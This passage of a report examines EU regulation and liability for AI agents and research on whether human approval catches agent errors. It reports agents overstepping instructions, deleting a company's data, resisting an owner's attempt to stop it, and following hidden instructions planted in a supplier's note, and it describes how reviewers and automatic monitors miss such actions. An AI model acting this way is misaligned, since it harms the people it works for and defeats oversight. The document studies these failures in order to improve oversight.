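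The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. Its draft classification guidelines were open for comment until July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026. They won't be binding, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*). The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that show which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to examine.

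### Who pays when a personal agent does harm

People harmed by an agent can in some cases claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

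The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss, which makes it less useful for harm caused by personal agents.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Permanently deletes family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Turns off the heating in winter, so that pipes burst | Yes, for the damage to the home |
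| Pays for the wrong flight | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, the data is for professional use |
| Takes a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list | No, there is no injury, property damage or lost data |

Proving a defect in an agent can be difficult, because a request that failed once may succeed the next time. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the agent was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, and can't exclude its liability by contract. A cap like Doctronic's $200 would therefore not limit a European patient's claim for an injury that the directive covers.

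A court may reduce the compensation if the owner is partly to blame. For example, it might award less to an owner who turned off an approval step. It would be harder to blame an owner who kept a default setting that let every command run.

The directive exempts free and open-source software if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. An OpenClaw user could therefore have nobody to claim from under the directive, though a company that sold the agent as part of its own product could be liable. The company that provides the model might be liable for a defective component, but this is less certain when the agent's owner connected the model.

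A stranger who loses money through somebody else's agent has to rely on ordinary national law, and usually has to prove that the owner or another party was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When the purpose changes during the job

A common criticism of the Act is that it assumes a system has a fixed purpose. That assumption works for software that only scores CVs, but a general agent gets its purpose from the user, and the purpose can change while it works. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to put the most important emails first, and the inbox contains 40 job applications. The agent sorts those too, and the owner reads only the top five. The agent has in effect ranked the applicants, although neither the provider nor the owner intended it for recruitment.

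Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, argues that the Act is flexible enough to cover agents. It cites the assessment of connected agents as one system and the broad reading of intended purpose. Article 25 also covers customers who deliberately give an agent a new job. Classification by purpose also avoids regulating every general agent as if it ran a power station, which would burden millions of people who only want their email sorted.

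The reply works for deliberate uses, including three of the four jobs here, but it doesn't help the shop's applicants. If the provider has properly excluded recruitment, the agent isn't high-risk when it leaves the provider, and the shop owner may never notice that they have changed its purpose. The provider could reduce the problem by using software to detect job applications and leave them in order of arrival unless the customer has set up the agent for recruitment. This filter would miss some applications, but it would protect more applicants than an exclusion in terms of service that the owner hasn't read.

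## Whether human approval catches an agent's errors

Human oversight under the EU AI Act, Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah and Waymo's remote assistance all depend on people noticing errors. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them wrong output and counting how often they accept it. People caught between 5% and about 75% of errors, depending on the task and the display.

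### What users approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they are willing to object when they have something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

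Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. That can be sensible with code, which a programmer can test and change back, but an agent deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to interrupt it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people can also approve actions repeatedly for reasons such as habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

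Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, while finance and several other fields each made up no more than a few percent. Retrieving patients' medical records was among the types of action with the highest risk scores.

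These are one company's figures on its own products. Claude classified each action from the information available to it and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% comes largely from software work, and the share of irreversible actions would be far higher for an agent that renews prescriptions.

### Planted errors

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how many bad requests people miss, which approval rates can't show. It had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

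The company used this study to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they caught only 5% of clearly dangerous commands, so more careful users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

Adding the testers' review to the automatic check would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. They did worse than usual on these commands, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

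People did better in a simulation of everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. One group of 34 had to approve or deny all 18 of an agent's actions during a fictional day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6% of those. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

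Some of these approvals may not have been errors. A traveller may be glad that the agent called the airport, although Yan counted the call as overreach because the task didn't include it. The participants also had an easier job than Anthropic's testers, because they read descriptions in plain language and saw an unwanted action every two or three requests instead of once in a session.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defects that made a test fail but often missed those that passed the available tests, and many were highly confident anyway. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect.

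A description of the agent's work can add to this false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants had an agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a clearer display, which helped another 12 people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When these participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often gave the agent's reasonable process as their reason.

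### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Training and experience only partly protect doctors from automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

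| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. The comparison is strong because the same doctors read cases with correct suggestions and cases with wrong ones. But the AI product was fictitious, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a suggestion can influence a doctor, but it doesn't measure how many errors doctors miss in practice.

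*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice reduced accuracy to below what participants achieved without AI. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably solve the problem and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation. Clinicians also accepted computer errors before today's AI. In a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, they accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

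The evidence from Utah is a little weaker still if the reviewing doctors saw the agent's recommendation before forming their own view, because some of their 91% agreement may then reflect its influence.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Catching an error also takes skill, which people may lose if they stop practising. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of doctors in Poland who had become used to AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

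The fall may have had other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382 (comment for the UK's Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have found less because they were busier. According to Scimex, the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study and called for further research.

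A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
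| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

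*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results from doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors. Across the studies, loss of skill remains plausible but unproven. In all of them, the tool points something out while the doctor still does the examination. Someone who only approves an agent's finished work gets less practice, so the risk of losing skill may be greater.

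### A thousand actions a day

Even a skilled and careful reviewer has limited time. Suppose an agent takes N actions a day and gets a share e of them wrong, and a reviewer spends s seconds on each and catches a share c of the errors. The review then takes N × s seconds, and the number of errors that get through is

M = N × e × (1 − c).

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 actions works for 8 hours 20 minutes without a break. If the agent makes an error in 10 of those actions (1%) and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, three are still approved.

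The 70% catch rate is an assumption. The table compares it with measured rates, including one from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. The review times are based on how long people took in each experiment.

| Reviewers | Time for 1,000 actions | Errors caught | Errors that pass, out of ten |
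|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 8 h 20 min | 70% | 3.0 |
| Yan's group that approved every action | About 2 h 10 min | 59.6% | 4.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a conventional prompt | About 4 h 30 min | 45% | 5.5 |
| Anthropic's testers, whole sessions | Not reported | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | Not reported | About 5% | 9.5 |

The people in these experiments reviewed far fewer than 1,000 actions. Yan's participants each made at most 18 decisions and the volunteers each made 12, and between a third and a half of the requests they saw were bad. A reviewer who sees one bad request in 100 probably pays less attention, so the last row may be closest to how people review at the end of a long shift.

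The company could instead have the reviewer check only irreversible actions. If these were 0.8% of the agent's actions, the share Anthropic measured, the reviewer would check eight a day. The next table assumes that the agent also errs in 1% of these.

| What the reviewer checks | Time per day | Reversible errors that pass | Irreversible errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, catching 70% | 8 h 20 min | 3 a day | One every 42 days |
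| Everything, catching 5% | 8 h 20 min | 9.4 a day | One every 13 days |
| Irreversible actions, 30 seconds each, catching 70% | 4 min | 9.9 a day | One every 42 days |
| Irreversible actions, 5 minutes each, catching 90% | 40 min | 9.9 a day | One every 125 days |

At the same catch rate, checking only eight actions lets through as many irreversible errors as checking everything, and saves more than eight hours. If the company spends some of that time checking those actions more thoroughly, it may let fewer errors through. The 90% is also an assumption, but five minutes is at least long enough to open the file or call the customer.

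The drawback is that about ten reversible errors a day go through unchecked, and somebody still has to notice them before they do damage. The company also has to identify the irreversible actions correctly. Yan built an AI classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. If 14% of irreversible actions bypassed the reviewer in the last row, an irreversible error would get through every 55 days instead of every 125.

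Limiting human review to actions that are hard to reverse also saves almost no work where nearly every action is hard to reverse. A doctor who reviews 1,000 prescription renewals a day, for example, would still have to review nearly all of them.

Software could instead choose which actions a person reviews, based on how dangerous they are. The automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. If it also caught 89% of errors, as it did with planted commands, the reviewer would see about 13 blocked actions a day, nine of them real errors, and one error would get through. But these rates come from different tests. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic does not regard it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It also looks for dangerous commands, so it might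 miss a wrong dose or the wrong patient's appointment, either of which could look like an ordinary request.

### Blame without protection

If reviewers miss so many errors, requiring human review may do harm. Many policies let a public agency use a controversial algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people can't reliably do this job, so the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer. After a harmful decision, the agency and its supplier can also blame the official who approved it, even though that official chose neither the system nor the workload.

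Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before it uses the algorithm. The public would be able to examine both the justification and the evidence.

The argument applies to the reviewer who has 1,000 actions a day to review. Making that person responsible prevents none of the errors and gives the company less reason to improve the agent. The American Medical Association has a similar worry about doctors who can't adequately oversee an AI system.

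Human approval still has some value. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the unwanted actions, all of which would otherwise have gone ahead. A named person can also listen to a patient or customer who objects. Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules that require a reviewer but don't require evidence of what the reviewer catches.

In its February study, Anthropic also opposed rules that require approval of every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would instead focus on whether people can monitor the agent and step in. The company benefits if its customers' agents can run without interruption, but the test with planted commands supports its objection. Its alternative also needs evidence, since Summer Yue was watching her email agent and still couldn't stop it from her phone.

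### What better design can change

The usual reply to Green is that people fail at oversight because companies design it badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) agrees that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities it requires, but treats this as a problem for developers and employers to solve. They could, for example, ask for approval less often, give reviewers more useful information and have a second person check consequential actions.

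Many approval requests give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run every action without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

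Hossain and colleagues tested a more informative approval request. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer who sees only this last step, as happens when only irreversible actions are checked, has no reason to refuse. The researchers' request quotes the user's restriction and states that the file contains raw invoice rows.

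| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The statement of consequences may have improved on the log, which contained the same facts, but the difference could be due to chance. People took the longest to review the log, so more time doesn't guarantee better decisions. With both displays, people approved seven of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. With the statement of consequences, they also refused more legitimate requests and found the work more demanding.

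Reducing the number of requests is less certain to help. In another of Yan's groups, 35 people wrote standing rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Yet 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. Some of the people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended, which makes this comparison less reliable. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Yan's data don't show why, but people may have felt that their rules already protected them. Fewer requests help only if people review the remaining ones more carefully, or if firm rules settle the dangerous cases beforehand.

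A company also has to measure whether its reviewers catch errors. IMDA suggests tracking response times and rejection rates, which is a start, but a 3% rejection rate could mean that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer is inattentive.

Planting errors can help distinguish the two, and would give the IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed a way to test whether human oversight works as a control. Software would have to block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it, so that a fake prescription, for example, never reaches a pharmacy. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

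Testing a reviewer on 100 planted errors takes about five months at one error per working day. If the reviewer catches 70, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. A team of ten, tested at the same rate per person, could produce a group average in two weeks. The company can then use the results to set workloads. If its reviewers do much worse after 50 requests, as Anthropic's testers did, someone else should take over before then.
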